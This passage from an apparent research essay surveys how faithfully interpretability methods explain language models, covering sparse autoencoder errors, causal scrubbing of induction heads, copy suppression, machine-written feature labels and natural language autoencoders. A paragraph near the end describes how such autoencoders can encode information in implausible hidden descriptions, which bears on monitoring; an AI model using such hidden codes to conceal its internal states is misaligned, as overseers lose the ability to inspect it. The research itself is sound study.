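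Another of their experiments, which bears more directly on the bet, tested whether the unexplained part matters to the model's predictions. If it were noise that the model doesn't use, the SAE could leave it out without raising the loss. They added the linear and nonlinear parts of the error back to the reconstruction one at a time and measured how much the model's loss improved. Both parts helped roughly in proportion to their size, with the linear part perhaps helping slightly more. An SAE that never captures the nonlinear part will therefore keep making the model's predictions worse.

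Attempts to remove the nonlinear part of the error had limited success. The slower search for feature strengths left it almost unchanged, and SAE reconstructions of the attention heads and MLP that feed into the same place predicted between 4% and 14% of it. Engels and colleagues suggested adding a small set of dense directions to an SAE to carry whatever the sparse features miss. This would probably lower the loss, but people would then have to explain those directions too. The simplest repair, adding the predicted linear error to every reconstruction, has the same problem because it takes a matrix of nine million unlabeled numbers for an activation with 3,000 entries.

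### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

Before that work, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors look unusually harmful. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or points equally far from the original activations in a random direction. The reconstructions raised the loss more. He called the errors pathological because the two replacements would have raised the loss about equally if only the size of the error mattered.

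Engels and colleagues report that follow-up studies by Heimersheim and others found that the effect disappears when the SAE error is compared with a move in the direction of the difference between two real activations. Such a move did as much harm as the SAE error, probably because most random directions have little effect on the model's later layers. Suppose those layers respond mainly to 100 of the 768 dimensions. A random error would put only about 13% of its squared length into those 100, while the difference between two real activations would put much more there. An SAE error probably resembles the difference between real activations more than a random error, since it consists of things that were present in the activation.

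So the finding no longer looks like evidence of a special defect in SAEs. It is still a reason to be wary of relying on variance explained, because 10% missing variance can harm a model's performance far more than 10% random noise. The dispute hardly matters for the compute measure, which includes the damage whatever its cause.

The first token of a text is a more extreme example. In most layers of GPT-2 small, its activation is more than ten times as long as the others, and SAEs reconstruct it with a very small normalised error. Yet Gao and colleagues found that replacing it damaged the model's predictions more than replacing those at other positions. They suspected that later tokens rely on it when the attention heads have nothing else to attend to.

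### Newer designs

Several newer SAE designs focus on how the model behaves when it uses the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues mention an early version of this idea, which is to train the SAE to preserve the model's output probabilities, with less emphasis on matching the activations.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a training term that protects information simple functions can read from the activations. In an experiment on GPT-2 small, the researchers looked for the weakest version of the term that reduced the loss of this information by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1% of an ordinary SAE's. But the mathematical guarantee covers only functions refitted to the reconstructions, so it doesn't apply to a patched model's loss, which depends on later layers whose weights stay fixed.

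*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes SAEs smaller by letting each feature write to only a few entries of the activation and by sharing weights between the encoder and decoder. The main test uses Pythia-70M, with 4,096 features and 512 entries per activation. An ordinary decoder would need 2.1 million weights, while one whose features each wrote to 32 entries would need 131,000. This could greatly shorten a description that has to include the SAE, and it might make very large dictionaries more practical, but it doesn't by itself lower the reconstruction error. The paper scores its SAEs by loss recovered relative to zeroing the activations, which can't be converted into training compute without the underlying losses.

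Larger dictionaries also remain a goal. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the basic design of 2023.

Variance explained can mislead when comparing SAEs across model sizes. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), an informal research log, describes a case in the middle layers where variance explained rises as models grow, while the SAE does more damage to their predictions. The log attributes this to larger models having activations with more variance. For example, if the variance is 10 and the squared error is 2, the SAE explains 80%. If the variance rises to 40 and the error to 4, the SAE explains 90%, although its error has doubled. The log's author says the result is not evidence of a hard limit on interpretability, and recommends judging SAEs mainly by the patched model's loss.

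With open models, anyone can measure that loss. The public SAEs for Gemma and Llama cover every layer, so researchers could also insert several at once and see how quickly the loss grows. Converting the loss into training compute is harder. For example, many SAE papers use GPT-2 small, which is the smallest model in its family, so there is no smaller GPT-2 to compare the patched version with.

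## How well have people explained single components by hand?

Researchers have explained attention heads and neurons directly, without SAEs, and a few have measured how much of a component's effect their explanation preserved. In the best-known result, the explanation preserved 77% of the effect of one attention head in GPT-2 small, but that figure drops sharply under a stricter test.

### Causal scrubbing

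Greenblatt, Shlegeris and their colleagues published a general test for such explanations in 2022. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* starts from a simple idea. If an explanation is right, researchers can scramble everything it treats as irrelevant, and the model should perform as well as before. The test has four steps:

1. State what each part of the model computes and which of its inputs matter.
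2. Replace each part's activation with one recorded on a different input, chosen at random from those on which the stated quantity has the same value.
3. Replace everything else with activations from inputs chosen completely at random.
4. Measure the loss, and compare it with the losses of the intact model and of a baseline.

Suppose a small network receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), the researcher may replace A's activation with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both pass the check. If A really checks whether the first number is greater than 6, the replacement changes A's output from "no" to "yes", and the loss will probably rise. The test makes all the permitted replacements at once, working backwards from the output, and averages over many random choices.

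A low score shows that the explanation is missing something, but an explanation can score well and still be wrong. The test can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores a part of the model that hurts performance on the test data. Redwood suggested letting an adversary add detail to the explanation wherever that changes the score most.

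Redwood first applied the test to a tiny transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two less detailed versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version recovered 72%. Even 72% overstates how good the explanation is. The scrubbed network had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 from ignoring the string and always giving a 26% chance of balance, the true average. Its loss is so high because the network is very confident even when it is wrong.

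### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again later, the head attends to the earlier "ley" and makes the model more likely to predict "ley" next. In the standard account, this takes two heads. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of "ley" records that it follows "urs". The induction head then uses that record to attend to "ley" and copy it.

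*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. A head matches a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, then copies values from the positions that match. Under strict induction, the query depends only on the current token, each key only on the token before its position, and each value only on the token to be copied. Running the two induction heads on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows how much of that 0.053 increase each explanation recovered, for each path alone and for all three together.

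| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict induction | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also matches on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also treats three heads as always reading the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also adds special cases for quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

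Short accounts tend to leave out special cases like these. In "I've", for example, the head that normally attends to the previous token skips the apostrophe and attends to "I". The team reached 91% by leaving four first-layer heads unscrambled, but doing so explains less about how those heads work. The team also said at the outset that none of its explanations would be fully specific or fully understandable.

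In the December 2023 dialogue, one of the sceptics said that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation on the measure they preferred. The same person guessed that replacing the heads with code for strict induction would recover 10 to 20% of the loss, and another participant thought this fitted Redwood's results. The published figure of 35% is higher because the team measured it only after tokens where induction tends to help. The score across all tokens is lower, which is consistent with the guess but doesn't confirm it.

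The dialogue doesn't define the favourite measure. If it was training compute, the two figures are easy to reconcile. In the earlier worked example, an explanation of a whole model that recovered 15% of the loss would recover about a hundred-millionth of the compute, if the curve holds that far out. Another participant doubted the figure could be as low as 1% for small attention-only models, but thought it possible for big ones.

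Nanda replied that he had never claimed these heads do nothing else. Anthropic's paper on induction heads had already described "fairly abstract and fuzzy versions of pattern completion". Nanda listed variants such as matching longer sequences and choosing between two earlier continuations. He thought induction heads showed that a model's insides are not incomprehensible. The scores support that, since a rough idea of the mechanism recovers a third of the effect, but they also show that recovering the rest takes a lot of work.

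Shlegeris drew a harsher conclusion in a January 2024 review posted under *Causal Scrubbing*. He called the results negative and said they had led Redwood to give up interpretability a few months later. He thought nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model. Another researcher replied that the test had confirmed explanations of some toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

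### Copy suppression

The strongest candidate for an exception is L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, counting from zero. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), a project supervised by Nanda, tried to explain what the head does on OpenWebText, a copy of the model's training data. Most earlier work had used narrow tasks.

Attention head L10H7 stops the model from repeating words too readily. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the word's score, which leaves more probability for "war". The weights fit this account well. When the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most for 85% of the vocabulary. When the model is about to predict a token, the head's attention weights favour that token in 96% of cases.

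To find out how much of the head this covers, the team deleted everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next, and they kept only the part of the output that lowers the score of the token attended to. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original, using the KL divergence $D$, and compared this with removing the head's direct effect on the output:

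$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{effect removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. Other measures and a stricter version of the test gave different figures:

| What the team kept | Measure | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | KL divergence | 77% |
| Copy suppression | Average loss | 82% |
| Copy suppression | Size of the change in loss at each token | 45% |
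| Attention recalculated from predicted tokens alone | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related words and learned corrections | KL divergence | 61% |

The gap between 82% and 45% arises because L10H7 worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. For example, if removing the head raises the loss by 3 at one token and lowers it by 2 at another, and the explanation is wrong by +1 and −1, the errors cancel in the average. The explanation then scores 100% on average loss, but only 60% when the absolute error at each token is counted.

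Greenblatt's measure uses average loss, so the relevant score is the more favorable one, 82%. That is still far below the 99.7% that each part needs in the worked example. If people could explain every part of that model to 82%, the patched model would recover about 0.01% of the compute.

The test was also generous because it filtered the head's real output, so the strength of the attention came from the model, not the explanation. McDougall and colleagues wrote that they do not explain precisely when or how strongly copy suppression happens. The same kind of filtering recovered more than half of the effect of many other late heads, for which copy suppression isn't the proposed explanation. A good part of the 77% may therefore reflect how much the filter lets through.

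The stricter test took away some of this help by recalculating the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each earlier token, and the score fell to 25%. The team raised it to 61% by including related words, such as plurals, and learning two corrections for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so the corrections add about 100,000 numbers, half as many as the head's own weights. In the dialogue, Nanda gave 30 to 40% for the more specific explanation, which lies between the two published figures. One of the sceptics replied that 30 to 40% is not a complete explanation.

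The unexplained part is mostly the query. Some part of the head's input other than the predicted token also affects where the head attends, and the team didn't know what it represents. It may not indicate a second function. The team examined the 57 worst failures of the 61% version among 6,000 cases, and in 39 of them the head attended mainly to a capitalised word, which suggests that the test had missed copy suppression of names. Nanda also believed that the team had found no examples where the head mattered for another reason. People may well have correctly identified what L10H7 does without being able to predict how strongly it does it.

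### The French neuron

Nanda's French neuron poses the same problem in a simpler form. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which he co-wrote, found neurons in Pythia-70M that are active on text in one language. He admitted in the dialogue that the team hadn't tried very hard to show that the French neuron is active only on French, because they had studied it on European Parliament proceedings rather than the model's broad training data.

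But even an accurate label that scores well can leave out what a neuron contributes. Suppose a tenth of the text is French, and the neuron's strength is 0 on other text and either 1 or 3 on French, equally often. Someone who knows only that the neuron responds to French will predict 0 on other text and 2 on French. Those predictions explain 78% of the variance overall, but none of the variance within French text. If later layers already get the language from other neurons, and use this one to tell formal from informal French, the label describes none of what the neuron contributes.

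Two neurons with the same label can matter to very different degrees. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) compares a neuron that detects German with 229 others that were also good German detectors at some point in training. Replacing the main neuron's activation with its average raised the loss on German text by more than 10%, while doing the same to most of the others made little difference. Part of the main neuron's effect comes through later neurons, which combine its signal that the text is German with the preceding tokens to complete common German sequences. A direct test of the label would replace the neuron with a plain on/off signal for German and measure how much of the increase in loss this avoids.

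### Attention patterns as computer code

Unlike the copy suppression test, a newer approach meets the requirement of predicting a head's behaviour from the text alone. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed a language model examples of a head's attention patterns and asked it to write a Python program that reproduces them. They did this for every head in four models, with up to 3 billion parameters, for about 150 dollars. They then chose the best program for each head from the whole collection, and in GPT-2 this was usually one written for a different head.

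Replacing a quarter of the heads' attention patterns raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by as little as 16% on average, which is a 0.15-nat rise in loss. That rise would leave 7% of the training compute in the worked example and 40% in a weaker model with a reducible loss of 1.0 nats. These conversions are rough because Hayes and colleagues measured perplexity on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and also used those stories to write the programs.

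The replaced heads were the easiest ones. Many attend mostly to the first token and contribute little, and in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, deleting up to a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. Replacement did better than deletion in the other two models, and in TinyLlama when more than a quarter of the heads were replaced, so the programs do capture some of what the heads do. But they describe only which tokens a head attends to. The model's own weights still determine what the head copies from those tokens, and the MLPs remain unexplained.

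### From small models to large ones

All of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones, so any conclusion about large models is an extrapolation. Hayes and colleagues report that their programs fit larger models better, with an average overlap of 69% for GPT-2 and 79% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This trend is weak evidence, because the paper's appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and describes the Llama matches as moderate, and because many of the heads compared attend mostly to the first token.

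In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues found heads like L10H7 but didn't work out their mechanism. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows heads that suppress repeated names in models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, using fixed sentence templates. In the smallest model, the selected head puts 93% of its attention on the second mention of the name, compared with 34% in the 410-million-parameter model. This may be because the larger model divides the job among several heads, which would make each one harder to explain.

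Even on a narrow task, knowing that an attention head matters doesn't show what the head does. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) removes heads from Qwen and Llama models, then restores them at only some positions in the text. On a task with digits, restoring one important Llama head while the model wrote its answer repaired all the damage, but restoring it on the prompt repaired almost none. Another important head showed the reverse pattern.

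Researchers also picked induction heads and L10H7 because they already had a promising idea of what those heads do. A component picked at random, as Greenblatt's test requires, would probably be harder to explain.

Nanda replied, without relying on the scores, that superposition might be making heads and neurons messy, in which case good SAEs could help. He would still be surprised if they reached the precision the sceptics wanted. The sceptics found this coherent, but pointed out that it is a different argument from saying current results look promising. If heads and neurons are the wrong units to explain, then successes with them are poor evidence for SAEs too, and the case for SAEs has to rest on how well people or machines can explain SAE features.

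## How well do machine-written explanations of features perform?

Machine-written explanations of SAE features often do well on the usual tests, but they did badly on the one closest to Greenblatt's. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran that test in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, replacing one layer's features with predictions made from written explanations. The model then performed about as badly as it did with the layer's output set to zero.

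### From examples to labels

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models do most of the work. The method goes back to 2023, when OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open version for SAE features. It has three steps:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each feature is active.
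2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
3. Give another language model only the description and some new passages, and measure how well it can tell where the feature is active.

They used this method on SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with 16,000 to 262,000 features each. The label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on a test where guessing gets 0.5. Another label, which begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", covers almost any noun and scored 0.68.

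SAE features scored much better than neurons, and features from larger dictionaries scored better than those from smaller ones. Larger language models also wrote better labels, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were not much better than Llama 3.1 70B's, and both were about as good as a person's. Good scores don't prove that a model learned the features, since features from SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score well too.

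Writing the labels costs about $200 per million features, but checking them is expensive. The table shows the cost of five scores with Llama 70B as the judge, and how well each score agreed with people's ratings of 81 explanations.

| Score | What the judge does | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength at every token | $3,600–18,700 | 0.60 |
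| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Sorts whole passages into active and inactive | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Checks whether the label makes active passages easier to predict | not given | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the label is to each passage | about $50 | 0.32 |

At these prices, labelling the 16 million features that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-4 would cost about $3,200. Checking the labels would cost about $94,000 by detection and at least $576,000 by simulation. Labelling and scoring with newer models can cost more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used GPT-4.1 on 540 features, at a cost of $5 for labelling and $45 for scoring.

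### What the scores miss

Simulation is the closest of the five to Greenblatt's test, but researchers normally report only how well the predicted strengths correlate with the true ones. They also choose passages in a way that favours broad labels. Most combine passages that strongly activate the feature with some random text, because a purely random sample would contain very few active tokens.

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind this open version, gave an example in a July 2024 blog post. Suppose a feature is active on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad. A judge using it will mark every "stop", but the correlation will still be high because few test passages contain the word in other contexts. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "won't".

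Detection and fuzzing test inactive passages more thoroughly, but a label can do well on detection by describing the right kind of text without identifying the active token, and on fuzzing by identifying the token without the context. Both tests also use equal numbers of active and inactive examples, whereas real features are nearly always inactive.

Suppose a judge using a feature's label correctly classifies 90% of the tokens where the feature is active and 90% of those where it is inactive, which gives a score of 90% on a balanced test. If 32 of 32,768 features are active at each token, an average feature is active on one token in 1,024. On ordinary text, only about one in 115 of the judge's predictions that such a feature is active would be correct.

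Random inactive passages also make the test too easy, because they rarely resemble the active ones. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the label will probably omit that condition and still get a perfect score. In an informal check, the researchers turned labels into exact text-matching rules and compared the matches with the features' activity. About half the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

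In a harder test, a language model writes new text from the label, and the text should activate the feature. EleutherAI found that many labels failed this test, though the model that wrote the text may have contributed to the failures. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. One label described web development instructions, but text written from it never activated the feature, which responds to the programming language Dart. The other described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

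### Weak activations

Many features are weakly active on text that doesn't fit their label. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) shows a feature whose strongest activations are all in code, while its weaker ones appear in many kinds of text. Short labels therefore involve a compromise between specificity and coverage. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples were more specific but missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on examples of every strength covered more of them but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

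Weak activations can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on one tenth of its active tokens and strength 2 on the rest. The weak activations then account for 26% of the feature's total squared strength, and a label that explains only the strong ones misses that share. One response, used in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, is to make every feature either on or off, so that a label doesn't have to predict strengths.

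Some features are hard to describe from the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation, though no simple description fits the text that activates it. They added a sixth score, which tests whether a label predicts how the model's output changes when researchers strengthen the feature. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this score. A label like "promotes words about reputation" could be correct and useful, but Greenblatt's test would still require predicting from the input when the feature becomes active.

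A low score therefore has several possible causes. *DECODE* (2026) notes that SAE features have no known correct explanations to compare labels with, so users can't tell from the score whether the feature is incoherent or the label is bad. The distinction doesn't matter for the bet, because either problem raises the model's loss.

### Rewriting one layer in English

Paulo and Belrose, both at EleutherAI, measured that loss directly. They worked with Pythia-160M, a small language model, and trained a transcoder to replace the MLP in its sixth layer. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at each token. A language model wrote a one-sentence explanation of each feature, and the rest of the experiment went as follows:

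1. Llama 3 8B read an explanation and a passage, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the last token fitted the explanation.
2. The researchers averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one. If Llama gave 90% to a rating of 0 and 10% to a rating of 5, the prediction was 0.5.
3. They adjusted the predictions so that each feature was active about as often, and as strongly, as it normally is.
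4. They kept the 32 strongest predictions, used the transcoder's decoder to turn them into a layer output, and measured the model's loss on the next token.

The adjustment in the third step matters a great deal. If a feature is active on one token in 1,000, the adjustment keeps only the ten highest of 10,000 predictions above zero and gives the highest one the largest strength. It uses statistics of the dataset as well as the explanation, as the rules proposed in the 2023 dialogue allowed.

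Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved at many points in training. Paulo and Belrose could therefore look for a copy with the same loss as the patched model, and did not need a fitted scaling curve.

| What replaced the MLP | Share of training data that gives the same loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its true feature strengths | 25% |
| Transcoder with strengths predicted from explanations | 10–15% |
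| Zero | About the same as with explanations |
| Predicted strengths without the adjustment | Barely any |

For a model of fixed size, the share of training data equals the share of training compute, so this is very nearly Greenblatt's measure. The figures are probably a little high. A copy saved partway through a long training run usually has a higher loss than a model trained on a schedule planned for that smaller budget, so the second model would need less compute to match the patched one. The figures are also rough, because the saved copies' loss on these passages didn't fall steadily over training.

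The transcoder alone brought the model down to 25% of its training compute, so even perfect explanations of its features could not have reached 75%. The explanations recovered close to none of the loss caused by zeroing the layer. A simulator that ignored them and called every feature inactive would have had only a slightly higher loss. The patched model kept 10–15% of the compute mainly because the rest of the network was intact.

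Replacing only some of the features gave similar results. When the researchers chose the features with the best detection scores, the damage was still close to that of setting the same features to zero, and it was worse than zeroing when they chose features at random, as Greenblatt's test requires. Without the adjustment, they couldn't replace even 20% of the features and preserve the model's performance. Labels with higher detection scores better predicted when features were active and inactive, so detection measures something relevant, but even the best labels weren't good enough.

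The same experiment with an SAE on the residual stream gave similar results. The SAE alone reduced the model's performance to that of a copy trained on about 10% of the data.

The adjustment itself may have caused some of the damage. Paulo and Belrose estimated it from 10,000 predictions per feature, which is very few when a feature is active only once in several thousand tokens. When they used the true distribution of strengths on the test passages, the explanations did better than zeroing. That test isn't fair because it uses information from the test data, but they expected a similar improvement from 100,000 predictions per feature. They couldn't check this because it would have taken too much computation, as even 10,000 passages required about 327 million separate predictions.

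Other details of the experiment made the test harder or easier for the explanations. Llama 3 8B is a weak simulator by current standards, and each explanation was only one sentence long. On the other hand, the researchers predicted features only for the last token of each passage and in only one of the model's 12 layers. They expected that rewriting every MLP would probably make the model unusable. They also reported the median change in loss because a few passages had very large changes, whereas Greenblatt's measure uses the mean, which includes those passages in full. The transcoder also benefited from a "skip connection", a matrix that passes information straight from the layer's input to its output, which no explanation covered.

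### Why a small error rate is too large

Paulo and Belrose blamed most of the failure on false positives. On average, their simulator recognised an inactive feature as inactive about 80% of the time. More than 32,700 features are inactive at each token, so a 20% error rate produces about 6,500 false activations, compared with 32 real ones. Even a simulator with 99% accuracy on inactive features would produce more than 300 false activations. The adjustment removed many false activations, but it also set many correct predictions to zero.

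The problem gets worse with larger dictionaries. Suppose an SAE has 1 million features, 50 of them are active at a given token, and the simulator finds all 50.

| False-positive rate | False activations | Share of predicted activations that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 33% |
| 0.0005% | 5 | 91% |

A false-positive rate of 0.1%, though excellent on an ordinary test, adds about 1,000 false activations here. If all the features have equal strength and their directions are at right angles, the false activations contribute 20 times as much squared length to the reconstruction as the real ones, making it far worse than a reconstruction of all zeros.

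Keeping only the 50 strongest predictions can still be worse than setting everything to zero. If the simulator can't distinguish the 50 real activations from the 1,000 false ones, it will keep two or three real ones on average. Each mistake counts twice, once for the real feature it leaves out and once for the false one it adds, so the squared error is about 95, compared with 50 for zeroing. Under these assumptions, more than half of the chosen features must be correct to beat zeroing. This may be why random features in Paulo and Belrose's experiment did worse than zeroing.

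A better-calibrated simulator could stop explanations from making the model worse than having no layer at all. Each of the 1,050 predicted features has about a 5% chance of being active, so the simulator could give all of them 5% of their usual strength. The squared error would then be 47.6, slightly better than zeroing. But recovering most of the performance requires knowing which features are active.

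The usual tests are also too small to show whether a label is precise enough. If a judge makes no mistakes on 100 inactive examples, researchers can be 95% confident only that its false-positive rate is below 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.0005%, they would need about 600,000 examples per feature, again with no mistakes. The examples would also have to include near misses, such as "stop" without "don't" before it.

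Paulo and Belrose suggested showing the explainer pairs of very similar features, so that the labels would have to describe the difference. A simulator could also compare many labels at once and choose the best matches, instead of making a million separate decisions. But a large dictionary may contain dozens of features for closely related patterns, and the labels would have to be precise enough to distinguish them. Rare features are especially hard to label because the explainer has fewer examples. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues sampled, and another 15% were active at most 200 times.

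### Better explainers and simulators

Since that experiment, researchers have trained language models specifically to write labels. One of these, *SAEExplainer*, named specific objects in Dart code when explaining the Dart feature, and new text written from its label activated the feature strongly. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) inserts a feature's direction into a trained language model, which then completes the phrase "The target concept is:", so labelling a new feature requires no example passages. Narrower labels like the one for Dart should reduce false positives, but it remains to be shown how much of a model's performance the labels preserve.

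Simulators have improved too. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), GPT-5 predicted the strength of one feature of Llama 3.1 8B in 24 new cases. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true strengths, so a straight-line fit would explain about 45% of the variance. That is respectable for a short explanation, but the test covered only one feature, which the researchers had already found useful, and 24 cases are too few to detect a small false-positive rate.

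EleutherAI found that giving the explainer extra information, or asking it to reason step by step, often led it to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer labels. The explainers were 2024 models, and stronger ones may do better. Paulo and colleagues also noted that current scores don't account for an explanation's length, so an explanation could score higher but fail the bet's requirement that it be succinct.

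### Turning activations into text and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from Anthropic that doesn't use a dictionary of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes up to about 500 tokens of text. The reconstructor predicts the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. Greenblatt and Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had independently proposed a similar design in 2023.

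The texts contain information that the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of the line, the verbaliser's text mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the text, converted the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not work on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 at a suitable layer.

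NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations. Explained variance can't be converted directly into training compute. *ReSAE* (2026), for example, describes SAEs that explain less variance than ordinary ones but preserve more of the model's performance when inserted in several layers at once. For a rough comparison, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies that their largest SAE explained about 70–77% of the variance in GPT-4's activations, and that SAE recovered about 10% of the training compute. If NLA errors do similar damage, substituting an NLA's reconstructions would also recover far less than 75% of the training compute.

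A text of 500 tokens is about 375 words, while listing the labels of 65 active features takes 1,300. But the reconstructor is most of a language model, and nobody has explained how it turns the text into an activation. An SAE's decoder is much simpler, since it only adds fixed directions.

NLA results also address a different question from the one in the bet. The verbaliser receives the true activation as input, so its text is closer to an SAE's list of active features than to a general explanation of when those features are active. The early stage of NLA training is closer to Greenblatt's test, because the verbaliser learns to imitate summaries that another Claude model wrote from the passage alone. At that stage, the NLA explained only 30–40% of the variance.

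### Do better reconstructions have truer descriptions?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor relies on hidden codes rather than the plain meaning of the texts. They paraphrased the texts, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the exact wording doesn't carry much of the information. But the texts often made false claims about the passage, such as naming a king who didn't appear in it. General themes were more reliable than details. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the difference was noisy.

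*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an NLA that was first taught to write implausible descriptions, for example that a recipe was about dogs, and then trained in the usual way. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were still implausible. In an NLA that started with plausible descriptions, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training. This is compatible with the translation test, because if "dogs" consistently stands for recipes, the French word for dogs works just as well as a code.

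Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, also cautioned against relying on reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that his system's descriptions picked out the correct activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as evidence that the conversion to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes on the same activations were better at classifying them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that variance explained compares two vectors without testing any claim in the text between them.

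The descriptions are still useful, however. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about a text's author, such as age group or native language. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. All their measures of the descriptions improved early in training, but some later got worse even as reconstruction kept improving. For instance, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem.

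Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they did it only briefly at the end. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) likewise found useful information alongside unsupported claims, and looked for a different training reward that would weaken the link between better reconstruction and false claims.

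The compute NLAs require limits how widely people can use them. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors after the initial stage, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Reusing an NLA can save some of the training. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied existing NLAs to lightly retrained versions of the same models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

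Anthropic has released NLAs for open models, so outside researchers could run a substitution test by putting the reconstructed activations back into a model and measuring its loss. Ten thousand tokens would be enough for a first test, since Paulo and Belrose used 10,000 passages and predicted features at one token in each. A stricter version would have a second language model write each description from the passage alone. Comparing the two losses would separate what the descriptions can convey from what can be predicted without looking inside the model.

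## Are sparse autoencoder features the right pieces to explain?

Better labels would not help much if sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are the wrong things to label. An SAE finds sparse patterns in a model's activations, but some of these may come from the text the model is reading and play no part in how it computes. Even with an accurate label for such a feature, people would learn mostly about the text.

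### A network that draws animals

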